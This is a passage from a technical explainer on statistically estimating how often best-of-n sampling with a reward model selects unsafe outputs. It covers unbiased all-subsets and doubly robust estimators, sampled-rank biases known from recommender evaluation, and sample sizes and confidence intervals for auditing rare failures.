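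An ordinary reward model also gives no warning when every candidate is unsafe, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero that would separate a good winner from the least bad one. Rho (2025), in *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, proposes to change the training data. When labellers compare outputs, they can also reject all of them, a choice that economists call the "outside option". The model fixes the score of this option at zero, and the probability that a labeller picks output i becomes:

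P(i) = exp(r_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(r_j))

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting everything, which gives the scores a meaningful zero. A labeller is more likely to accept an output than reject it if its score is positive, so a system can withhold the highest-scoring output when its score is too low.

A fixed threshold of zero isn't enough when there are many draws. Suppose that every output for a prompt is unacceptable and the reward model gives 5% of them a positive score. A single draw passes the threshold 5% of the time, but the best of 32 passes 81% of the time. Rho therefore raises the threshold as the number of draws grows, using scores from prompts on which the generator rarely produces anything acceptable. In the experiment, the threshold is 0.26 after 4 draws and 0.75 after 32.

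The test was small and did not involve safety. A language model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, "acceptable" meant positive in tone, and a sentiment classifier was used instead of human labellers. As the budget rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the winners improved, but the number of unacceptable winners with positive scores rose from 104 to 210. Drawing two batches of 16 and applying the higher thresholds reduced that number to 63, but the system then approved only 66% of the acceptable winners, compared with 95% at a threshold of zero. The published counts add up to 2,000, although Rho reports 1,000 test prompts, so the percentages are safer to use than the totals.

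A system that withholds the winner can return a stock refusal instead, which makes the idea attractive for safety when the generator produces nothing safe. However, the calibration can miss difficult prompts. Rho finds them by counting how many outputs the reward model scores above zero, so a prompt on which the model wrongly approves many bad outputs looks easy and drops out of the calibration. A threshold also doesn't stop the unsafe outputs that cause the harm under model B, because they already score above every safe one.

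## How is the unsafe selection rate estimated from a pool of samples?

The most direct way to estimate A_n for one prompt is to run best-of-n many times, with fresh outputs each time, and have the safety judge label the winners. The share of unsafe winners is an unbiased estimate of A_n, with the usual standard error for a proportion. For model B, whose A_64 is 3.15%, a thousand runs would give a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points, but would require 64,000 outputs and a thousand labels for one prompt and one value of n.

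To estimate an average over prompts, one run on each of many randomly chosen prompts is enough, but even this takes a lot of compute when n is large. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that generating 12,500 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them with two reward models took about 700 hours on A100 chips, even though the generator had only 1.4 billion parameters. That provides one run per prompt at n = 12,500. A hundred runs per prompt would take about 70,000 hours.

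### One pool for every budget

The alternative is to draw one pool of K outputs for each prompt, then score, label and reuse them. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, describe the usual estimator and credit it to WebGPT, a 2021 project that trained a language model to answer questions using a web browser. The estimator takes every subset of n outputs from the pool, finds the highest-scoring output in each, and calculates the share of subsets in which that output is unsafe.

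Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by score, with rank 1 for the lowest and rank K for the highest. The output at rank j wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the j − 1 outputs below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, that happens in C(j−1, n−1) of the C(K, n) subsets. With y_j = 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one, the estimate is:

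Â_n = Σ_j y_j · C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n), for j from n to K

The estimator is unbiased. Any n positions in the pool, such as the first n outputs drawn, hold n independent draws from the generator, so the best of them is unsafe with probability A_n. The estimator averages the yes-or-no results from these subsets. Each result has expectation A_n, so their average does too, however much the subsets overlap. The argument requires n ≤ K, so estimates for larger budgets have to come from extrapolation. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that the same principle is behind pass@k, a common measure of whether a model can solve a programming problem within k attempts.

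The table shows the weights for a pool of five and the estimates for two pools that each contain two unsafe outputs. The unsafe outputs are at ranks 2 and 4 in the first pool and at ranks 1 and 5 in the second.

| n | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Estimate, unsafe at 2 and 4 | Estimate, unsafe at 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
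| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both pools, the unsafe output scores higher in three of the six safe-unsafe pairs. The estimates therefore agree at n = 1 and n = 2, where they depend only on the unsafe share and the pairwise rate. They differ when n is 3 or more.

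Labelling the whole pool can be expensive if the judge is a person, but most labels hardly affect the result when n is large. With K = 1,000 and n = 64, the top 70 outputs carry more than 99% of the weight, so the other 930 labels together can change the estimate by less than one percentage point. An auditor estimating much smaller rates can label further down the ranking. The outputs below the top 200 carry less than a millionth of the weight.

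### How noisy the estimate is

The highest-scoring output in the pool has weight n/K. At n = K it has all the weight, so each prompt yields a single yes or no, as one direct run would. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, for example, the largest n equals the pool size, so the last point on each best-of-n curve depends on one selected output per prompt.

For smaller n, a useful comparison is a cruder method that splits the pool into K/n separate groups and treats each as a direct run. That method has variance (n/K)·A_n(1−A_n), and averaging over all subsets never has a higher variance. The size of the reduction depends on where the unsafe outputs fall in the ranking. With K = 640 and n = 64, averaging over all subsets cuts the variance by almost half if safe and unsafe outputs are mixed at random throughout the ranking, but by only about 1% for model B.

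Model B gains so little because reusing the outputs in billions of subsets doesn't add more of the rare unsafe outputs that beat all the safe ones, and the estimate depends on how many of those the pool contains. About 73% of pools of 640 outputs contain none, which gives an estimate of zero. Most of the others contain exactly one, which gives an estimate of 10%. No single pool can give an estimate close to the true rate of 3.15%.

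For the same reason, the number of subsets should never be used as the sample size in a standard error. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) simulate selection by drawing batches without replacement from pools of 960 scored outputs, and omit error bars because they are hard to compute correctly for such draws. If the prompts are a random sample, a simple solution is to compute one estimate per prompt and take the standard error of those estimates. This covers both the noise within each pool and the differences between prompts. A larger pool reduces only the noise within pools.

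Estimates at neighbouring budgets share most of their data, so a curve of A_n against n can look smooth and still be imprecise. If a point is chosen after seeing the curve, its interval should also allow for that choice. In one of the programming failures in Gui and colleagues, the programs that the reward model Eurus-RM-7B selects are correct most often at n = 2, and 5.9 percentage points less often at n = 32. Because the team picked the peak by looking at the curve, they used a wider interval that allows for the search, from 1.8 to 10.0 points. The decline is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

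### Drawing with replacement

Picking n outputs from the pool at random with replacement gives a biased estimate, even if the process is repeated a few thousand times. At K = n = 64, the top output should win every time, since the only subset of 64 is the whole pool. Sampling with replacement picks it at least once with probability 1 − (63/64)^64, or about 63.5%, and in the remaining runs a lower-ranked output wins.

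A set of 64 picks contains only about 41 different outputs on average, so the shortcut estimates the unsafe rate for a mixture of budgets around 41. If extra candidates make the selected output safer, the estimate is too high. With model B, extra candidates make the selected output less safe, so the estimate is too low, averaging 2.0% instead of 3.15%. Underestimating is the worse error for a safety audit because it happens with the reward models that become more dangerous at large budgets.

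The bias shrinks as the pool grows. With a pool of 640 outputs, 64 picks include about 61 different outputs, and the average estimate for model B is 3.0%. But the exact weights are easy to compute, so there is little reason to accept any bias.

### Tied scores

Ties are common if the scores are whole numbers from one to ten, as when a chat model grades the outputs. Best-of-n breaks ties at random, but sorting puts tied outputs in a fixed order, so the formula gives them different weights. If the file lists the safe outputs first and the sort keeps that order, unsafe outputs rank above the safe outputs they tie with.

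The solution, which Gui and colleagues prove correct for random tie-breaking, is to average over the tied outputs. Suppose L outputs in the pool score below the tied group, and E outputs score at or below it. The winner comes from the group in C(E, n) − C(L, n) of the subsets, so the group contributes:

(share of the group that is unsafe) × [C(E, n) − C(L, n)] / C(K, n)

Suppose the outputs at ranks 4 and 5 in the pools of five had the same score. At n = 3, the top score belongs to this tied pair in nine of the ten subsets. One of the two outputs is unsafe, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for both pools, instead of 0.3 and 0.6. The same estimate applies to a system that always returns the first of the tied outputs, because the draws come in random order.

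### One label per prompt

The all-subsets estimator needs a label for every output that has a real chance of winning, but sometimes the only labels come from past use. In an example from Schweisthal and colleagues, a car manufacturer might have drivers' feedback on the single answer that a third-party assistant gave to each request. The manufacturer can draw and score more answers to the same requests, but it can't ask the drivers about them. The team proposed the doubly robust estimator for this situation in October 2026.

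The logged answers come from the generator without selection, so they have to be reweighted to represent the answers that best-of-n would return. Each answer's weight is the density ratio, which is the probability that best-of-n returns the answer divided by the probability that the generator produces it. Computing this ratio would normally require the generator's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. For best-of-n, however, the ratio depends only on the answer's score quantile u. Without ties, it is n·u^(n−1), the same weight as in the formula for A_n.

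We can estimate this ratio with M unlabelled outputs for the same prompt. If L of them score below the logged output, the estimate is:

ŵ = n · C(L, n−1) / C(M, n−1)

The weight ŵ is n times the share of possible sets of n − 1 rivals that the logged output would beat. It is unbiased whenever M is at least n − 1. Multiplying each label by its ŵ and averaging over prompts already gives an unbiased estimate of A_n. This estimate is noisy because most logged outputs have weights near zero and a few have weights near n.

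To reduce the noise, the method adds a predictor that estimates how likely each output is to be unsafe, based on its text or score. The method first applies the all-subsets formula to the predictions for the whole pool, including the logged output. It then corrects the result with the one real label, by adding ŵ times the difference between the label and the prediction for the logged output.

For example, suppose n = 3, the pool has unsafe outputs at ranks 2 and 4, and the predictor gives the output at rank 4 a 20% chance of being unsafe and the others 10%. The first step gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.13. If the logged output is at rank 4, it ranks above three of the four unlabelled outputs, so ŵ is 1.5 and the correction is 1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2. The total is 1.33, which is too large to be a probability, but only the average over many prompts has to make sense. The correction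 averages 0.17 over the five outputs that could have been the logged one, so the average total is 0.13 + 0.17 = 0.30, as in the table.

"Doubly robust" usually means that an estimator works if either the weights or the predictions are right. Here the weights are right on average by construction, so bad predictions can add noise but not bias. The proof assumes that the logged and unlabelled outputs are independent draws from the same generator with the same settings, that the reward model and predictor were fixed without using the logged labels, and that two different outputs never have the same score. Real logs can easily break the first assumption, for instance if the provider has since updated the model, or if people only left feedback when something went wrong.

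### Results on mathematics problems

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with three generators and two reward models. The labels recorded whether each final answer was correct, so none of these results concern safety. Each of 3,973 problems had 512 stored answers. In each of 500 repetitions, the team gave the method the label of one random answer per problem and compared the resulting estimate with the accuracy calculated from all the labels.

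At n = 256, the average estimate was within one percentage point of the true accuracy in all six combinations. Individual estimates were typically off by 4 to 10 points, compared with 16 to 20 points for weighting without a predictor. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, because very few labels carried much weight at this budget. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative, fell from 3,973 at n = 1 to about 25 at n = 256.

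Using the predictor without correction gave typical errors of 1 to 10 points at n = 256, smaller than the full method's in all six combinations. But those errors were nearly all bias, so more data wouldn't have helped. The intervals never contained the true value, and the user couldn't have detected the problem from the output.

A poor predictor can also make the full method noisier than weighting alone. In a simulation, the team gave inflated scores to a few rare, low-quality outputs, as in model B, and used a predictor that overrated the same outputs. At n = 8, the full method's interval was about half as wide as the interval from weighting alone (0.052 against 0.097), but at n = 256 it was wider (0.455 against 0.377).

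### Choosing a budget

The same estimates can help to choose the budget n. Schweisthal and colleagues calculate a lower confidence bound for each budget's improvement over n = 1, with a margin wide enough to cover all the candidate budgets at once. They choose the budget with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chosen budget is at least as good as n = 1 with about 95% probability. This is safer than picking the budget with the highest estimated accuracy, because estimates for large budgets are noisy and the highest one may be highest by luck.

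The hardest test was a combination in which selection only made things worse, so the right choice was n = 1. Picking the budget with the highest estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of repetitions. Using the lower bound instead reduced this rate to 14%, still well above the intended 5%, and allowing budgets up to 512 raised it to 33%. With weighting alone, the rule made a harmful choice only 1% of the time, but its wide intervals also made it miss real improvements. When the best budget would have gained 3.1 points, it gained 0.4 on average, compared with 2.2 for the full method.

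### When the label is harm

The mathematics works for any yes-or-no label, so we can replace "correct" with "safe" throughout. We can then use the rule for choosing n to look for a budget that reliably lowers the unsafe rate. The guarantee covers only the average over prompts, so the chosen budget could still raise the unsafe rate on some of them.

The bigger difference is that unsafe outputs are usually much rarer than wrong answers. Suppose we had 3,973 logged outputs from prompts that all behave like model B, and wanted to estimate A_256, whose true value is 12.0%. The logs would contain about 40 unsafe outputs, but around 38 of them would score too low to have any weight. With weighting alone, each of the other two would add about six percentage points to the estimate. In 14% of such sets of logs, no unsafe output would score high enough to count, so the estimate and its standard error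 would both be zero.

A predictor that recognised these outputs as unsafe would help a great deal. But the main predictor in the GSM8K tests was based on the reward model's own score, and a similar predictor would probably rate model B's worst outputs among the safest. The correction removes this error on average, but it relies on the few logged failures that happen to score highly. The intervals already miss the true value too often for mathematics, and they may well miss it more often here.

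An auditor who can obtain new labels can get a more precise estimate by labelling the winners of a direct run. The doubly robust method needs at least n − 1 extra outputs per prompt, so it reduces generation very little compared with a direct run. Labelling the winner of one direct run on each of the 3,973 GSM8K problems would have given a 95% interval at most 3.1 points wide. With the same number of evaluation labels, the doubly robust intervals at n = 256 were 13 to 36 points wide.

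## What goes wrong when a harmful output's rank is read from a small sample?

Even a large pool can miss the outputs that matter most, like the one in 2,000 that cause all the failures under model B. Sometimes, though, an auditor already has a harmful output, perhaps from a red team (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) or a user's complaint. A quick test is then to draw m safe outputs for the same prompt, score them all, and see where the harmful one ranks, which is called its sampled rank. When m is small, the sampled rank can be a poor guide to how the output fares against many more competitors.

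### First among 99

Let V be the share of the generator's safe outputs that score below the harmful output. V is the score quantile u with the other unsafe outputs left out, and its average over all unsafe outputs is the pairwise misranking rate θ. Ignoring ties, the harmful output beats each sampled safe output with probability V. The draws are independent, so the number it beats, R, follows a binomial distribution:

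P(R = r) = C(m, r) · V^r · (1 − V)^(m−r)

The sampled rank is m − R + 1, and the harmful output comes first with probability V^m.

Suppose one safe output in 1,000 scores higher than the harmful output, so V = 0.999. The harmful output then ranks first against 99 safe outputs with probability 0.999⁹⁹, or about 91%. Against 9,999 safe outputs, around ten score higher on average, and the probability that the harmful output ranks first is about 0.005%.

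The result of best-of-n also depends on the number of candidates. If the candidates are this output and n − 1 safe ones, the system returns the harmful output with probability V^(n−1), which is 94% at n = 64, 37% at n = 1,000 and 0.005% at n = 10,000. An auditor who sees this output rank first among 99 and concludes that nothing scores higher would put all three probabilities at 100%.

In the other 9% of tests, the result is far too low. At least one of the 99 safe outputs scores higher than the harmful one, and usually exactly one does. The estimate of V is then 98/99, and raising it to the power of 999 gives 0.004% for n = 1,000. So the test can only give 100% or almost zero for a probability that is really 37%.

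### Three recommenders

Researchers have studied this problem in recommender systems, which rank a catalogue of films, songs or products for each user. To test a system, they hide an item the user is known to have chosen and check how highly the system ranks it. Ranking the whole catalogue is slow, so many researchers rank the hidden item among about a hundred random ones. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) showed that this shortcut can reverse which of two systems scores higher.

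Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, illustrate this with three made-up recommenders, a catalogue of 10,000 items and five test users. Recommender A ranks the hidden item 100th for every user. Recommender B ranks it 40th for two users, and 8,437th, 9,266th and 4,482nd for the other three. Recommender C ranks it 2nd for one user, and 212th, 743rd, 1,548th and 5,342nd for the other four.

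The table compares four measures computed on the full catalogue with their averages over 1,000 repetitions of a test that uses 99 random items. With one hidden item at rank r, average precision is 1/r and NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) is 1/log₂(r + 1). Recall at 10 is the share of users for whom the hidden item is in the top ten.

| Measure | A, full | B, full | C, full | A, sampled | B, sampled | C, sampled |
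|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.990 | 0.555 | 0.843 | 0.990 | 0.555 | 0.843 |
| Average precision | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.101 | 0.630 | 0.336 | 0.325 |
| NDCG | 0.150 | 0.122 | 0.208 | 0.724 | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| Recall at 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.567 |

C has ten times the average precision of the other two on the full catalogue, but it comes last in the sampled test. A has perfect sampled recall even though it never gets an item into the real top ten, because an item ranked 100th out of 10,000 has on average only one of the 99 random items above it.

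The order changes because sampling removes most of the advantage of a rank near the very top. The exact values of 1/r for items ranked 2nd and 100th are 0.5 and 0.01, a ratio of 50. In the sampled test, the item ranked 2nd nearly always comes first, and the item ranked 100th often does too. Their average values of 1/r, calculated from the binomial distribution, are 0.995 and 0.64, a ratio of about 1.6. A gets the 0.64 five times, while C gets the 0.995 only once, so A scores higher.

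More repetitions wouldn't help, because these differences are in the averages themselves. The longer version of *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* warns that the low variance of sampled measures can be misleading for this reason. A larger sample helps, but slowly. With around 500 random items, C has the highest average precision, but A still appears better than B even though the two are equal. Recall needs about 5,000 of the 10,000 items to be reliable.

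The area under the ROC curve is the exception because it falls by the same amount for each place lost. The average of such a linear measure over samples depends only on the average sampled rank, which is proportional to the true rank (counting from zero). With a single comparison item, the average of every measure is linear in the true rank. Rendle points out that any sensible measure then orders recommenders in the same way as the area under the curve.

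These reversals also occur with real systems. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, tested six models that predict what a user will interact with next. On three of four datasets, at least one pair of models changed order between a test with 20 random items and the full catalogue. The team averaged over all possible samples of 20, so an unlucky draw can't explain the changes. On the Wikipedia data, adding a count of past interactions to one model seemed to raise its average reciprocal rank by 0.0037 with 20 items, a difference that could be chance, but lowered it by 0.0266 on the full catalogue.

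When two reward models are compared by how often a harmful output ranks first, a small test can make the one that does worse in best-of-64 sampling look better. Suppose the first model scores every harmful output above 80% of the safe ones. The second scores 5% of harmful outputs above every safe output and the rest above only 10% of them. With five safe outputs per test, a harmful output ranks first 33% of the time under the first model and 5% under the second. In best-of-64 with one harmful output and 63 safe ones, the harmful output ranks first less than one time in a million under the first model and still 5% of the time under the second.

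### Outputs are not a catalogue

The binomial distribution applies unchanged to language models. It requires only independent draws and a fixed V, whether the draws come from 10,000 films or from an endless variety of texts.

Krichene and Rendle's main advice is to avoid sampling wherever possible and rank the full catalogue, which cannot be done here because nobody can list everything a language model might write. A larger sample gives a better estimate of V, but there is no complete ranking to check it against, and no finite sample can show that V is exactly 1.

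The outputs also have unequal probabilities. A recommender test usually picks each catalogue item with equal probability, while a generator may produce one stock refusal thousands of times and most other replies once. In best-of-n, the competitors come from the same generator, so removing duplicates from the comparison set would distort the estimate. Suppose that 90% of safe draws are the same curt refusal, which scores below the harmful output, and the other 10% are a hundred different careful replies that score above it. Counting every draw gives V = 0.9, so the harmful output beats 15 safe competitors 21% of the time. If duplicates were removed, V would be 1/101 and the estimated chance would be almost zero.

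Taking the comparison outputs from a source other than the generator causes a similar problem. Yu and Ha prove that when some items are more likely than others to enter the comparison set, the ranking that does best in the test is no longer the best ranking of the whole catalogue. In their extreme case, all the comparison items come from the user's own history, so a model can pick out the new item every time by preferring anything the user hasn't seen. A safety test that compared the harmful output only with hand-written refusals could have the same flaw, because a reward model that favoured refusals would pass even if it scored the harmful output above the generator's other safe replies.

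But unequal sampling isn't always a mistake. In *Don't recommend the obvious*, Pellegrini, Zhao and Murray (2022) defend sampling comparison items by popularity because it tests whether a recommender can pick out what is special to one user from items that many people like. The comparison set has to match the question, so for best-of-n it should contain safe outputs from the deployed generator at its usual settings.

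### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction is to scale the sampled rank up to the size of the catalogue. If r̃ is the rank among m random items and the catalogue has N items, the estimate is:

r̂ = 1 + (N − 1)(r̃ − 1)/m

This estimate is correct on average but very coarse. With N = 10,000 and m = 99, the only possible estimates are 1, 102, 203 and so on. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025) puts the expected error at at least about half of N/m, or roughly 50 places here. An item whose true rank is 100 comes first in the sample 37% of the time and so gets an estimated rank of 1.

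An unbiased rank estimate also doesn't make 1/r̂ unbiased. For recommender A, the rescaled average precision is about 0.38, which is better than 0.63 but still far from the true 0.01. C would still come last, at about 0.22. In Krichene and Rendle's experiments with real recommenders, rescaling noticeably improved the chance of ordering two systems correctly, so the toy example is an unusually hard case. Subbiah, Rendle and Aggarwal used the same formula while training recommenders (*Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling*, 2024), and it helped most when the samples were small.

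Language models have no N, so the equivalent of rescaling is to estimate V by R/m. This estimate is unbiased, and averaging it over randomly drawn unsafe outputs gives an unbiased estimate of θ. But raising R/m to a power generally gives a biased estimate of that power of V.

Krichene and Rendle's second correction adjusts the measure instead of the rank. Only m + 1 sampled ranks are possible, so one can choose the value to report for each in advance. Their bias-variance estimator uses the values that minimize the squared bias plus γ times the variance, summed over all true ranks. It did better than rescaling in their experiments, but it requires choosing a value for γ.

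*On Estimating Recommendation Evaluation Metrics under Sampling* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2021) takes a third approach and estimates how many users have their item at each true rank. Each true rank produces a different binomial distribution of sampled ranks, so the observed ranks follow a mixture of binomials. An iterative algorithm finds the mixture that makes the data most probable, and one can then calculate any measure from it.

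Jin and colleagues' results show that reducing bias has a drawback. The table gives two recommenders' recall at 10, in percent, with the spread of the estimates.

| Recommender | True value | Bias-variance, γ = 0.1 | Bias-variance, γ = 0.01 | Mixture of binomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiVAE | 18.4 | 26.3 ± 2.5 | 21.7 ± 6.1 | 20.8 ± 6.8 |
| itemKNN | 42.7 | 34.3 ± 2.0 | 38.3 ± 5.1 | 40.0 ± 7.2 |

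With γ = 0.1 the estimates are stable, but they shrink the gap between the recommenders from 24 points to 8. The mixture method recovers 19 points of the gap, but its estimates have about three times the spread.

All these methods also depend on their assumptions about how the true ranks are distributed. The original bias-variance estimator assumes that every rank is equally common. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) replaces this assumption with a distribution estimated from the data, and also reduces the weight on variance as the number of test users grows. On Yelp data, with samples of 100, these changes reduced the typical error in recall from 10–23% of the true value to 4–13%. For three of the five recommenders, the estimated distribution accounted for most or all of the improvement.

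Li and colleagues call the region above the highest-ranked sampled item a "blind spot". Coming first in a sample of 100 shows only that an item is probably in the top 1% or so, and no formula can recover its exact rank. They address this by doubling the sample for as long as the item still comes first, up to a limit. On data from Pinterest, this method used an average of 260 to 310 items per user and gave errors below 2% in NDCG, compared with 2.6% to 4.3% for the other methods with a fixed sample of 500.

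An auditor could do the same for harmful outputs that keep coming first, but R/m would then be biased because the sample size depends on the results. Suppose V = 0.5 and the auditor draws one safe output, then a second only if the harmful output beats the first. R/m is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.375 rather than 0.5. Li and colleagues fit the rank distribution by maximum likelihood, which remains valid when the sample size depends on earlier results.

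### The chance of beating n − 1 safe outputs

For best-of-n, we need V^(n−1). Estimating it as (R/m)^(n−1) gives a value that is too high on average when n is 3 or more. The power curve bends upwards, so overestimates of V raise the result more than equally large underestimates lower it.

An unbiased alternative, for the same reason as the all-subsets estimator, is the share of all groups of n − 1 sampled safe outputs in which the harmful output beats every member:

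C(R, n−1) / C(m, n−1)

The table compares the two estimates for V = 0.5, m = 5 and n = 3, where the true value is 0.25.

| R | Probability | Plug-in, (R/5)² | Unbiased, C(R, 2)/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5/32 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 10/32 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 10/32 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5/32 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The gap can be larger at higher budgets. With V = 0.9, m = 20 and n = 16, the plug-in estimate averages 0.33, while the unbiased estimate averages the true value, 0.21.

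The plug-in estimate is too high on average, but a single estimate can still be far too low, as in the tests where one of 99 safe outputs scored higher than the harmful one. The unbiased estimate can also be far off for a single output. When n − 1 = m, there is only one group, so the estimate is 1 if the harmful output ranks first and 0 otherwise. The unbiased estimate becomes useful when averaged over many harmful outputs drawn at random from the generator's unsafe ones. If unsafe outputs are so rare that two seldom appear among the same n candidates, the unsafe selection rate A_n for the prompt is roughly n·p times this average.

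No unbiased estimator of V^(n−1) exists when n − 1 exceeds m, the number of comparisons. The average of any estimator based on m comparisons is a polynomial in V of degree m or less, so it cannot equal V^(n−1) for every V. For example, an estimator based on one comparison can have only two values, one for a win and one for a loss, so its average is a straight line in V. For n = 3 the target is V², and a straight line can meet that curve at two points at most. Krichene and Rendle reach a similar conclusion for catalogues in the longer version of their paper, where m + 1 reported values would have to be right on average for N different ranks.

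A small sample can still give an upper limit on how often a harmful output wins against a larger number of safe ones. V^(n−1) never rises as n grows, so the rate at which harmful outputs beat m safe ones is, on average, at least as high as the rate at which they beat any larger number. The limit applies only when a harmful output is among the candidates, which larger budgets make more likely.

Estimating the whole distribution of V doesn't remove the restriction. With m comparisons per harmful output, the data depend only on the averages of V, V² and so on up to V^m, so the auditor can't distinguish two reward models that share these averages, however many harmful outputs it tests. For example, models A and B both have θ = 5%, so with one safe output per test, the harmful one wins 5% of the time under either model. With two, it beats both in 0.33% of tests under model A and 5% under model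 B. But for any m, other pairs of reward models share the averages up to V^m and differ in the averages of higher powers, so an estimate for a larger budget depends on the shape the auditor assumes for the distribution.

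## How many samples are needed?

An auditor can avoid assumptions about the distribution by running best-of-n directly at the budget that matters. The number of runs then limits how small a failure rate the audit can rule out. For instance, ruling out an unsafe selection rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no failures. At n = 64, that means generating and scoring about 192,000 outputs.

### No failures observed

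In each trial, the auditor draws a prompt at random, runs best-of-n once and gets a label for the winner (assume for now that the labels are correct). A trial returns an unsafe output with probability A_n, averaged over prompts, so T independent trials all return safe outputs with probability (1 − A_n)^T. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such audits:

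(1 − A_n)^T = 0.05, so A_n = 1 − 0.05^(1/T)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the bound is approximately 3/T.

| Trials without failure, T | Exact 95% bound | 3/T | Outputs needed at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 19,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 192,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | 1,920,000 |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying the risk of AI agents, traces bounds of this kind to papers from 1934 and 1983. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs.

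A system that meets the target can easily fail the test. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the target of 0.1%, 3,000 trials produce at least one failure 78% of the time. With one failure, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/T, so the auditor would need about 4,750 trials with no more than one failure to claim a rate below 0.1%.

The auditor has to choose between these two tests in advance. Suppose the true rate is exactly 0.1%, and the auditor plans 3,000 trials but extends the test to 4,750 after seeing one failure. The chance of wrongly passing the system then rises from 5% to 7.6%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* avoids this problem with "anytime-valid" bounds, which hold however often the auditor checks the results but require somewhat more trials.

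Splitting the results into categories also weakens the bounds. If the 3,000 trials cover 12 kinds of harm equally, each kind has only 250 trials and a bound of 1.2%. The probability that all twelve 95% bounds hold is below 95%, a problem that *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes for comparisons of language models. Allowing each bound a twelfth of the 5% error probability solves this but raises each bound to 2.2%.

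### Measuring a rate that isn't zero

Measuring a failure rate takes many more trials than ruling out a high one. If a single draw from the generator is unsafe with probability p, the share of unsafe outputs among T independent draws has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/T). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1−p)/(pT))

The same formula works for best-of-n with A_n in place of p. For a relative standard error of 10%, T has to be 100(1−p)/p.

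| True rate | Trials for 10% relative standard error | Outputs if each trial is a best-of-64 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 633,600 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | about 6.4 million |
| 0.01% | 999,900 | about 64 million |

In each row, the auditor expects to see about 100 failures. The relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures, so a million trials with four failures give a less precise estimate than a thousand trials with fifty failures. A relative standard error of 10% gives a 95% interval of about ±20%, so a true rate of 0.1% could easily be estimated as 0.08% or 0.12%.

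### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval is the observed failure rate f plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or f ± 1.96·√(f(1−f)/T). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of interval for language-model evaluations with many questions. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. This approximation is poor when there are only a few failures.

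When an audit has no failures, f and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero. If the true rate is 0.1%, 37% of audits with 1,000 trials have no failures, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate at most 63% of the time. Bootstrapping (resampling the observed results many times to see how much the average varies) doesn't help, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros. *Scoring What Matters* also points out that the interval shrinks to a single point when there are no failures.

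There are two common alternatives. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at f. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of f. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

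[f + z²/(2T) ± z·√(f(1−f)/T + z²/(4T²))] / (1 + z²/T)

The table compares the three intervals for 1,000 trials.

| Failures in 1,000 | Usual normal interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 2 | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0.05% to 0.73% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 20 | 1.13% to 2.87% | 1.30% to 3.07% | 1.23% to 3.07% |

With two failures, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is about a third too low. (The Clopper-Pearson limit for zero failures is 0.37% rather than 0.3% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on each side.)

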